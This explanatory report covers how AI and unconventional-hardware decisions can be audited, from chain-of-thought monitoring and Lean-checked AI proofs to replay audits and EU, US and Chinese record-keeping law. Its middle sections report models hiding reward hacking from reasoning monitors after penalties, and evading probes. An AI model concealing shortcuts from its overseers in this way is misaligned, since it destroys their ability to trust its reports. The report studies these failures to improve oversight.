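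Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in words. That is encouraging for a bank that owns its model. But an outside auditor may not be allowed to see the internal numbers, and a probe can only detect a fault already labelled in many examples. An employee who reads a chain of thought might notice a problem nobody had anticipated. A probe's score also gives the refused applicant no reason she could contest.

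The study used one small model, with a habit that the researchers had trained into it. The probe was also less dependable than it appears in the table, because with SIM-CoT it scored only 0.53 on the new common-sense questions.

### Writing less

Developers can also keep the words and train a model to use fewer of them. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this on three models with 4 to 8 billion weights, using three methods:

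- cutting the model off at a fixed length
- giving it a target length in the prompt
- rewarding it for being briefer than its other attempts at the same problem

They tried three target lengths, which made 15 combinations of model and setting.

Faithfulness was measured by asking other language models to predict a model's answer to a related case, with and without seeing its chain of thought on the original case. If seeing the reasoning raised their accuracy from 60% to 72%, it removed 12 of the 40 percentage points of error, giving a faithfulness score of 30%. Most of the tests involved predictions about people, such as whether a patient had diabetes.

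Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 combinations. With target lengths, the Olmo3 model wrote about 70% less and its faithfulness score fell from 38.4% to around 21%. But shorter reasoning is not always less faithful. One version of Qwen3 wrote 65% less, and its score rose from 29.8% to 33.1%.

The main cause was that the models' answers became less consistent. Before this training, Olmo3 predicted diabetes for every patient whose blood glucose was in the diabetic range, and for almost nobody else. Afterwards, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for those patients, about half of attempts for patients with slightly raised glucose, and a quarter for those with normal levels. The training did less damage to the wording of its reasoning. The model still named glucose as the main risk there, but this no longer predicted its answers well.

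Monitorability declined less. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave the models information about a user's political views or other preferences, then asked a monitor whether it had influenced the answer. The monitor's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, never fell by more than 0.08, even when the chains were up to 70% shorter. In medical questions with a misleading remark, such as a claim that most colleagues favoured a certain diagnosis, most scores fell by 0.1 or less. The exception was the shortest target length, 512 tokens, which lowered the score by more than 0.2 on all three models.

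Some of these very short chains no longer mentioned the remark. Others presented the remark as confirming a medical argument, although it had decided the answer. The damage depended less on the chains' final length than on how much training had shortened the model's usual reasoning. A bank could therefore probably shorten its model's reasoning moderately and still detect outside influences, but it would need to check that similar applicants still got similar answers.

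### Was the written reasoning ever the real process?

Less is lost when a model stops reasoning in words if the words never showed how it worked. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should treat hidden states as the main place where reasoning happens, and written text as only a partial view of it. Models often omit what influenced them from their written reasoning, and their hidden states can indicate whether an answer will be right before the relevant text appears.

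Wang also compared corrupting the text with corrupting selected hidden states. On school arithmetic, models scored 4.9 points higher with corrupted text than with corrupted hidden states. On a task that required a written plan for looking up facts, they scored 1.9 points lower. Wang therefore presents the latent view as a default with exceptions.

The case for the written record depends on such exceptions. Every written token becomes an input to the next step, so the text can affect the answer even if it doesn't describe everything behind it. Some problems also require more sequential steps than a model can do internally before it writes a token. Wang accepts that a chain of thought is easier to monitor when the harmful behaviour requires that kind of work. A third view is that the benefit comes mostly from extra computing time, rather than from the words or particular hidden states. In some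 tasks, meaningless filler tokens preserve much of the gain from a chain of thought.

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), published five months after Wang's paper, still treats as unsettled whether written reasoning causes an answer or only describes what the model has already worked out. Wang's result on the look-up task came partly from the task's design, which made success depend on the written plan. A bank could deliberately create the same dependence. Its model could write down the applicant's income and debts in a fixed format, and an ordinary program could subtract the debts from the income and make the decision. The written figures would then determine the result, although the model might still have picked the wrong ones for hidden reasons.

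### A penalty that taught a model to keep quiet

Even a useful written record can deteriorate if developers train the model on the record's contents. Google found such a case in a small training run, not part of any released model, where a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the results.

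During training, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%, but mentions of shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the model only by its written reasoning would have thought it was improving. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, about four times as many went unmentioned at the end of training as at the start.

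In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, though it comes from a single small run. OpenAI researchers had seen the same effect in 2025, when they deliberately penalised reward hacking in a model's chain of thought and the model learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat.

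Pressure on length is milder because it doesn't target incriminating sentences, which may be why monitorability mostly survived in the tests by Lewis-Lim and colleagues. Ferreira and colleagues note that models can also learn to evade probes, which monitor their internal numbers.

The bank could make the same mistake with good intentions by penalising its model whenever the reasoning mentioned a postcode. Postcodes might then disappear from the text but still influence the loan decisions. The bank would do better to leave the reasoning out of the training score and test the decisions for postcode bias, using pairs of applications that differ only in postcode.

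## Can a result be trusted when its steps cannot be followed?

For some tasks, nobody needs to know how a machine reached its answer. Suppose a nanowire network reports that 8,633 is 89 × 97. Finding those factors by hand can mean trying 24 primes, but anyone can confirm them with one multiplication. This is output checking: testing whether a result is correct without following how the machine produced it. The multiplication would be just as convincing if the network had guessed. (It doesn't show that 89 and 97 are themselves prime, which takes a separate check.)

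Checking the output allows an efficient but unreliable machine to do the hard part of a job. Suppose a conventional chip uses 1 joule to find an answer and a noisy chip uses 0.2. If the noisy chip is right 80% of the time, and an ordinary chip can check each answer for 0.05 joules, a confirmed answer takes an average of 0.25 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.31 joules, including failed attempts. The noisy chip still saves more than two thirds of the energy, although it leaves no record of its steps.

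Some answers are harder to check. Suppose the bank asks a program whether it can divide 200 employees into two shifts so that nobody works alongside someone they have quarrelled with. If the program answers yes and lists the shifts, a manager can check the list, but if it only answers no, the manager has nothing to check.

A certifying algorithm returns a result together with evidence that is easy to check. If asked whether employees can be split between two shifts so that no two who have quarrelled work together, it might support a "no" by naming three employees who have all quarrelled with one another, since two of them would have to share a shift. Meel, Chakraborty and Akshay (2023) point out in *Auditable Algorithms for Approximate Model Counting* that a successful check confirms only that one result, not that the program is free of bugs. But the checking program is usually much simpler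 than the one that finds the answer, so engineers can verify it more easily.

### Proofs that nobody has understood

The AI-generated mathematics of 2026 is the strongest case for trusting results without following the steps. In October, OpenAI published hundreds of results from an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

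In a unique game, a player gives each of many variables a colour from a fixed list. Each constraint links two variables, and the colour of one allows only one colour for the other. If the player can satisfy every constraint, a solution is easy to find. The player picks a colour for one variable, follows the constraints to the others, and tries the next colour if they clash. This method fails when even a few constraints have to be broken. The theorem in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) implies that it is NP-hard to tell games in which a player can satisfy 99% of the constraints from games in which nobody can satisfy more than 1%. Computer scientists expect that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that the problem can therefore be extremely hard even for someone who would accept a poor approximation.

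Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that, the day after the release, humans appeared to have understood almost none of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the central construction "some alien craziness" and could not read the paper without help from AI. Mathematicians could still accept the theorem because it came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets computers check proofs.

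A Lean file contains a statement and a proof. A program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from fixed rules, however long or badly explained the proof is. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one new checker takes about 100 seconds to go through the 2.5 million lines of Lean's main mathematics library. Some AI-written proofs are much larger. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, describes an attempt to check Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The blogger's own computer ran out of memory, so the job required a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

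### What people must still check

Lean can confirm that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement", according to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference. In an example from Xena, someone tries to state Fermat's Last Theorem by writing that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b and c when n is 3 or more. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false.

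People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote one that looked like the Goldbach conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 6 − 20 gives 0. Karazoupis used such a difference in place of an exact equation, so 3 + 3 counted as a valid sum for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because it was valid for the statement as written.

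Under the Unique Games theorem, there is a fast procedure that turns any puzzle of a standard hard type into a unique game in which a player can satisfy nearly all the constraints if the puzzle has a solution and hardly any if it doesn't. The theorem would be trivial if the procedure didn't have to be fast, because a slow one could solve the puzzle by trying every possibility and then output one of two games prepared in advance. A person reading the Lean version therefore has to confirm that it includes the time limit and defines it correctly.

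Even reading a statement can take a lot of work, because its meaning depends on definitions elsewhere. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has proved in Lean, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reported not having met anyone who had carefully checked all the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. It considered the proof's existence the best evidence that those definitions were right.

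People also have to check that the Lean code covers the paper's main result. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state that result, and Xena notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, proves only one of the paper's corollaries. Still, Lean code seems to be a useful sign of quality. OpenAI had warned that some results without it could have problems, and by mid-November three papers without Lean code had been retracted because of a sign error.

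The argument in a paper can be unsound even when its theorem is stated correctly in Lean and has a valid Lean proof. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, explain that an AI system translating a proof into Lean may change the argument until the kernel accepts it. They report such a mismatch between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Readers can rely on the Lean version to know whether the theorem is true, but if they read the paper to learn why, they may be reading a different argument from the one the computer checked.

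The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, because the kernel skipped a check. An outdated version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers published a fix an hour after the report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*).

The response was to check the checkers in the same way. With help from Anthropic's Claude, Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, produced a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof of its own reliability. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used it in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

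The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same category as malicious ones, and recommends checking both with a tool called comparator. Someone writes the intended statement in one file, and the AI system's proof goes in another. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, the tool guarantees that the proof is of the same statement, uses only permitted assumptions and passes the check by Lean's kernel. People then have to read only the statement and its definitions, not the proof.

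### Ease of audit as a resource

Evidence that is easy to check may be harder to produce. Meel and colleagues studied this trade-off in a counting problem. If a loan form has ten yes-or-no questions, a computer can easily count how many of the 1,024 possible sets of answers would qualify for a loan under a given policy. With 1,000 questions, it can't go through every set, so it has to estimate the count to within some factor.

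Meel and colleagues measure the difficulty of an audit by the number of variables in the formula the auditor must test. For the best-known method without randomness, this number grows as n² log² n, where n is the number of questions. They devised two other methods, with growth of n² and n log n. With 1,000 questions, and ignoring constant factors, the formula shrinks from about 100 million variables to 1 million or 10,000.

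The counting algorithm is easier to audit, but it has to solve harder problems along the way. Complexity theorists describe such problems with an oracle, an imaginary device that solves any problem of a given type in one step. The original method needs an oracle that can determine whether some choice works against every possible reply. The new methods add a layer, so their oracle must determine whether there is a choice such that, for every reply, some further choice works. The tradeoff is between ease of audit and the power of the oracle, not directly between ease of audit and time or memory, so it doesn't show how much more time or memory a real machine would need.

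Meel and colleagues mention in passing that counting methods that use randomness work better on large problems, but a single run can't produce a meaningful certificate. Anyone who requires a certificate has to use a slower, non-random method.

### Replaying a random sample

Most computing jobs come without a certificate, but a customer can still check whether the operator ran the agreed program. The simplest way is to rerun a random sample of jobs and compare the results. Suppose an operator falsifies 500 jobs, perhaps by using a cheaper model, and an auditor replays each job with a probability of 1%. The auditor has a 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, chance of missing all 500. This is true however many jobs the operator handled in total, as long as the operator can't predict which jobs the auditor will choose and a replay always exposes a false result.

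An auditor can replay even fewer jobs if the penalty for cheating is large enough. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a network in which owners of graphics processors run AI models for strangers. The network holds back each owner's pay for seven days and keeps all of it if an audit exposes cheating, so an owner who handles 200 jobs a day has 1,400 payments at stake. If cheating on one job gains at most one payment, and an audit detects it 90% of the time, cheating stops being worthwhile once the network audits one job in 1,260. Doubling that rate for safety means about one replay every three days for this owner. An owner with 20,000 jobs a day has 100 times as much at stake, so the network can audit a share of jobs 100 times smaller, which works out to the same number of replays.

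Lin and Zhang, who run an early version of such a network, derived these figures from a simplified model. They also show that the scheme works only if audits rarely accuse honest owners. If honest owners will accept losing at most 1% of their income to false accusations, an audit can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of honest jobs. Honest runs can differ between processors or batches, so exact comparison may require the deterministic serving methods, which add overhead. On an analog chip, the auditor would have to allow for noise, and a dishonest operator could hide small changes within that allowance.

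This kind of deterrent works on people who cheat for money, but it does little to prevent a malfunction or to stop an employee who wants to falsify one applicant's score and doesn't care about the pay.

An auditor can check ordinary web software by replaying every request without repeating every step. *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes how to group requests that took the same path through a program and carry out the steps they share only once. These audits were 5.6 to 10.9 times as fast as rerunning every request, and keeping the necessary logs added about 10% to the server's work. The method would probably save little with a language model, because different prompts put different numbers into almost every multiplication.

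### Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

A cryptographic proof lets a customer check a computation without repeating any of it. The operator turns the computation into equations between polynomials, which are expressions such as 3x² + 2x + 1. If any step is wrong, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree one million can agree at no more than one million points. If the customer picks one of a trillion points at random, the chance of missing the difference is at most one in a million. Other cryptographic techniques stop the operator from changing the polynomials after learning which point the customer picked.

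Such a proof can also keep data secret. The bank could prove that it applied its registered model to the woman's loan application without revealing the model's weights.

The proof is quick to check but takes a great deal of computation to produce. *State of the Art Report* (Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues, 2022) found that the available systems could handle only fairly small computations, mainly because of the resources needed to produce the proofs. Systems have improved considerably since then, and *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reported a proof for one run of a language model with 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. The run itself should take a graphics processor about a second at most, so the proof took on the order of a thousand times as long. That extra work would outweigh any saving from a more efficient chip. The equations also have to hold exactly, which rules out a direct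 proof of what happened in a noisy analog circuit.

Trusted hardware adds far less overhead. The processor runs the program in a protected area designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading or altering it. In a process called remote attestation, the processor then signs a fingerprint of the program with a secret key from the factory, and a customer can compare this fingerprint with that of the agreed program. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of less than 7% for typical language-model requests.

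With attestation, the customer has to trust the manufacturer and hope that nobody with access to the machine has extracted the signing key. Attestation doesn't require the computation to be repeatable, so in principle a manufacturer could build it into a noisy chip. The signature would identify the chip and the weights the operator loaded, but not the noise in a particular run.

### Checking a quantum computer

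An auditor can't log the intermediate states of a quantum computer without disturbing them, so checking its results matters even more. The answer to a factoring problem is easy to check, but some quantum programs produce samples, and no single sample is right or wrong by itself.

In 2019 Google tested a 53-qubit processor on a task of this kind. The researchers looked up how probable each observed outcome should have been and took the average. Suppose a program on two qubits should give its four outcomes with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A perfect machine would average 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05², or 0.365, while random guessing would average 0.25. A machine that scored 0.27 would be only slightly better than guessing.

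To check a quantum computer's results, an ordinary computer first has to calculate the correct probabilities, which becomes impractical for the programs that make a quantum computer worth having. Google's researchers therefore checked smaller and simplified programs and extrapolated to the hardest ones. A second quantum computer of a different design can also repeat the task, and agreement between the two is good evidence that the result is correct if their errors have different causes.

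*Classical Verification of Quantum Computations* (Mahadev, 2018) showed that an ordinary computer can in principle check any quantum computation by exchanging messages with the quantum machine. The machine must commit to a quantum state before the ordinary computer reveals whether the next question is a test. The method relies on a cryptographic problem thought to be hard even for quantum computers, and it needs many extra qubits and steps.

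### Decisions without a cheap test

A loan decision can't be checked the way a factorization can, by multiplying the factors. If the bank refuses the woman, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid. If it lends to her and she defaults, the decision may still have been sensible, because about five of every 100 borrowers with a 5% risk will default. The bank can compare predicted and actual defaults over thousands of loans, but only after some years and only for people it accepted. Employers also don't see how rejected candidates would have performed. Sentences are even harder to check, because judges disagree about what a crime deserves and no later event could prove one of them right.

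A bank could certify part of its decision by sending the woman the calculation showing she would be left with 910 euros a month, less than the 1,000 its rule requires. She could then check that the refusal followed from the rule, but not that the rule was fair. Replays, cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware can likewise show that the bank ran its declared model, but a biased model would pass all three tests.

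Sometimes the process is wrong even though the result looks acceptable. The model might have refused the woman because of her postcode, even though her debts would have justified a refusal. A judge might choose a sentence by rolling dice and happen to get a reasonable one. No test of the result would detect either wrong, but the applicant and the defendant would both have good reason to complain.

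A sample is also likely to miss rare failures. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake in one of every 100,000 decisions and handles a million a year. An auditor who replays 1% of them has less than a 10% chance of replaying any of the ten mistakes. The auditor would have to replay about 26% of all decisions for a 95% chance of including at least one mistake, and would probably still miss most of the ten. Even replaying a mistake would not reveal it if the model repeated it exactly.

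## What does the law require to be recorded?

Nobody can easily test whether a loan refusal was right, so an applicant who wants to challenge one depends on what the law requires the bank to record and explain. In the European Union, most of the rules on records come from the AI Act of 2024. Its most detailed duties cover high-risk systems, such as AI that assesses credit, screens job applicants or acts as a safety component in a medical device. These duties are divided between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into use under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own loan model is both provider and deployer.

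### An event log that suits the purpose

According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must make the system traceable to a level "appropriate to the intended purpose". They must cover events that help people identify risks and major changes to the system, and that help the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. Explaining a decision to the person it affected is not among these purposes. The article doesn't require the system to store its intermediate states, repeat its results exactly or write out its reasoning.

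Article 12 specifies in detail what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out wanted people in a crowd by their faces. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Even this list covers only inputs and events, so a network of tangled nanowires could in principle comply with it.

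The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is drafting a standard that makes "appropriate" more specific. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* interprets traceability under Article 12 as being able to reconstruct well enough from the logs how the system was functioning. An authority or the provider should be able to verify that the system still matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

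On an ordinary server, the bank could do much of this by logging a digital fingerprint of the model file. An analog chip needs more, because its weights drift after the bank writes them, and the file only contains the intended weights. The bank could run the same 1,000 invented applications every morning and log how much the scores had changed. This would use some energy, but far less than recording every current in the chip.

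The draft defines an event broadly. Changes in accuracy, input data or security can count, and so can an expected change that doesn't happen. For example, if the bank's software is supposed to send a tenth of refusals to an employee and one day sends none, that is an event.

Under the draft, the provider decides how much traceability the system needs by considering the harm it could do. If the harm would be irreversible, the logs must last until someone can identify and attribute it. This gives the provider a lot of discretion, and a company selling an efficient chip that records little has an obvious reason to decide that its system doesn't need much traceability.

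### Instructions, oversight and explanations

Article 13 also requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly. The provider's instructions must describe the system's accuracy, known risks and hardware needs, and how to collect and interpret the logs. The instructions must describe features that help explain an output only "where applicable", so this clause doesn't force a provider to build them.

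Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can notice anomalies, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. They don't have to follow the computation. An employee could oversee a language model that reasons in hidden states by comparing its decisions with the applications, although written reasoning would sometimes make this easier.

Article 15 requires the system to remain consistently accurate and robust throughout its life. A machine can meet this requirement without giving the same answer every time. A noisy chip that is right 94% of the time every month is consistently accurate, even though some individual scores would change on a second run. A chip whose accuracy falls as its weights drift would have more trouble meeting the requirement.

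Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. The log should therefore still exist for the woman who complained after a month, but it might have been deleted if someone complained to an employer eight months after being rejected for a job.

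The duty to explain, in Article 86, covers most kinds of high-risk system, including those used for credit assessment. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An event log alone would not provide this, because it can show that version 3.2 scored an application at 10:14 but not that the applicant's debts led to the refusal.

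### Later dates and unfinished standards

The EU has postponed the duties for credit assessment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date for uses such as credit and hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

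According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council took its decision on 29 June, and the presidents of both signed the regulation on 8 July. It came into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, dates the adoption to 29 May, which appears to be a mistake.

The regulation left the wording of Articles 12 to 14, 19, 26 and 86 unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) complains that it made cosmetic changes and delayed the demands on high-risk systems, which Raposo considers excessive, without fixing them. That description of the changes is accurate at least for record-keeping, since the same duties will start later.

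Some systems may never have to meet these requirements, because the Act will apply to a system already on the market before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain that once one unit is lawfully on the market, later units of the same type and model also qualify for the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

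This rule fits unconventional chips badly. Two analog chips of the same model can give different scores, yet selling the first would exempt the second. A chip that learns might also keep its exemption while its behaviour changes completely, because its maker could argue that the learning rule is the design and hasn't changed. A court might reject that argument, but the regulation doesn't address it.

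It is also unclear when people can start using the right to an explanation. Article 86, which grants the right, has applied since 2 August 2026, because the postponement covers only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk doesn't apply until December 2027. A bank could reasonably argue that nobody can use the right before then.

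The delay was partly due to late technical standards. If a company follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has accepted and published for this purpose, the authorities presume that it complies with the law. Without one, the company has to work out for itself how much logging is appropriate.

Two unfinished standards deal with logging. Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) explains that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical foundations, while the European one, prEN 18229-1, connects them to the AI Act. The vote on the international draft, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), ended on 10 February 2026, and the draft had reached its final stage by June. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed both standards as under development.

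The European draft went out for public comment on 28 May 2026, and CEN plans to publish the standard on 30 May 2027, about six months before the credit duties begin. In October 2026, the European Parliament counted only one finished harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

CEN and its counterpart for electrical standards, CENELEC, decided to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard if the public consultation has a positive result (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). They will then address comments from the consultation only in the next version. The first logging standard could therefore be published with weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

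### The right to know why a computer said no

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already gives people a right to an explanation, regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Someone affected by a fully automated decision with serious consequences can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, clarified this right on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22).

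A mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet suggested that the customer could not afford it. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and the dispute over the answer went through several Austrian authorities and courts before reaching the EU's Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The 20,000 pages of multiplications behind a small neural network's loan score would therefore not meet the requirement, even if they were accurate. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

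For the refused loan, the bank might write that a monthly debt payment of 1,000 euros instead of 1,100 would have raised the score from 0.58 to 0.61. It can work this out by running the model again with the lower payment. The ruling doesn't require exact replay, but this kind of explanation is much easier to produce if the bank still has the model as it was on the day of the refusal.

Noise makes the explanation harder to give. Suppose an analog chip scores this application at 0.58 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs. About a quarter of runs would reach the 0.60 threshold for approval. The bank could average 100 runs for each version of the application, which would reduce the typical error to 0.003 and show the effect of the debts clearly. But the actual decision also depended on chance, and an honest explanation from the bank would have to include that.

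A bank whose chip keeps learning would need a copy of the weights from the day of the refusal. If the bank used a language model, an unfaithful chain of thought would not describe the procedure the bank really used, even though it is already in words and easy to copy into the letter.

The Court also held that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law can't deny access in every case that involves a trade secret. This helps when vendors own the records and refuse to open them, although the applicant might never see the secret part.

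The right covers only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. If an employee considers the score and makes the decision, Article 86 of the AI Act should apply instead, once the classification of high-risk systems takes effect.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States and China

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has to notify a refused applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

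The official commentary on the rules describes how a lender can find the reasons in a points-based system. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed:

| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 38 | 40 | 2 |
| Existing debts | 15 | 30 | 15 |
| Time in current job | 21 | 20 | None |

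In this made-up case, the debts are the main reason. A neural network doesn't assign separate points to each factor, so the lender has to estimate how much each one contributed, for instance by changing one figure at a time and recalculating the score. That works on almost any machine that gives reasonably stable answers. But a nanowire network's state depends on everything it has processed before, so each test would also change the network.

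In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of these rules, issued guidance stating that lenders can't use the complexity of their algorithms as an excuse. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty to give reasons remains because it is in the act and its implementing regulation. In November 2025 the bureau also proposed to end liability under the act for practices that merely have unequal effects on different groups. That could weaken an important check on biased models, but the proposal didn't change the duty to give reasons.

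American lenders must generally keep a consumer's application for 25 months, along with the information they used to evaluate it and the notice they sent. This is about four times the AI Act's minimum for logs. But these records mostly cover inputs, outputs and reasons, and the rule doesn't require automatic event logs as Article 12 of the AI Act does.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is closer to the European approach. People can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on their rights and interests, and can refuse to accept such a decision if it was made only by automated means. Organisations must assess the risks before they use personal data in automated decisions, and keep the assessment and a record of the processing for at least three years. China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to keep network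 logs for at least six months. Neither law requires a record of every step in the computation.

### Can a chip that rewrites itself comply?

Kashif and colleagues argue that existing rules are inadequate for neuromorphic chips because regulators rely on measures of computing power, inspectable weights and records of training data. They claim all three fail for chips that work by spikes and learn in use. They discuss several countries' rules together, and their argument is weaker against the AI Act's high-risk duties than they suggest.

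Kashif and colleagues' point about computing power is correct for a different part of the Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps on numbers with a movable decimal point. A spiking chip might do equivalent work with few such operations and stay below the threshold. The Commission can still designate a model on other grounds, including the energy its training used and how many people use it. More importantly, the threshold doesn't affect the bank's duties, since a credit model is high-risk because of what it does, regardless of the hardware it runs on. The American reporting rule that they also cite, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ended in January 2025 when President Trump revoked the order behind it.

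One proposal is to publish the energy a chip uses for each result instead. This would help buyers compare chips, but it is a poor measure of danger because a harmless game and a faulty medical device could use the same amount of energy.

Article 11 requires technical documentation covering such things as a system's general logic, design choices, training data and tests. Kashif and colleagues mistakenly place this requirement in Article 13 and describe it as documentation of a system's internal logic. The provider doesn't have to hand over a copy of every weight. An outside body assessing a system can demand access to the trained model only after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. Credit systems don't go to an outside body, because the provider assesses them itself.

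The Act's drafters also allowed for models that change. The definition of an AI system in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* includes systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added a list of the technologies that assessment bodies can apply for permission to evaluate, with a separate code for systems that learn from their environment. Kashif and colleagues therefore exaggerate when they write that audit and certification "become obsolete" if a chip changes its own weights.

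Their argument about data is stronger. Article 10 sets quality standards for the data that developers use to train, validate and test a system, but a chip that learns in use also trains on data that arrives after the provider has finished those checks. Article 15 deals with part of this problem by requiring providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort what a system learns later. If the bank's chip refuses everyone from one postcode, it will get no repayment data from them and so cannot correct its mistake. The provider would have to prevent such a loop, perhaps by approving a small random sample of borderline applicants. A bank can list the repayments its chip learned from, but a camera that learns from everyone who walks past has no such list, and keeping all the footage would create a new privacy problem.

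The rules on substantial modification are the hardest for a learning chip to meet. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu covers a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Article 43 requires a new assessment after such a change. But for systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

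The provider of the bank's chip could use this exemption by declaring limits beforehand. It might state that the chip learns only from confirmed repayments, that its error rate on a fixed set of test cases stays below 8%, and that applications differing only in postcode always get scores within 0.01 of each other. Learning within those limits should not count as a substantial modification. If the error rate rose to 12%, the change would be outside the plan and would probably affect compliance, so the provider would have to assess the system again or restore an earlier set of weights. A provider that couldn't state any limits would find it very hard to use the exemption.

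Responsibility is less clear if the chip crosses a limit because of the bank's own data. A deployer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. The bank could argue that it made no modification because the chip changed by itself, while the provider could argue that the bank chose what to train it on. They would be wise to settle this in their contract.

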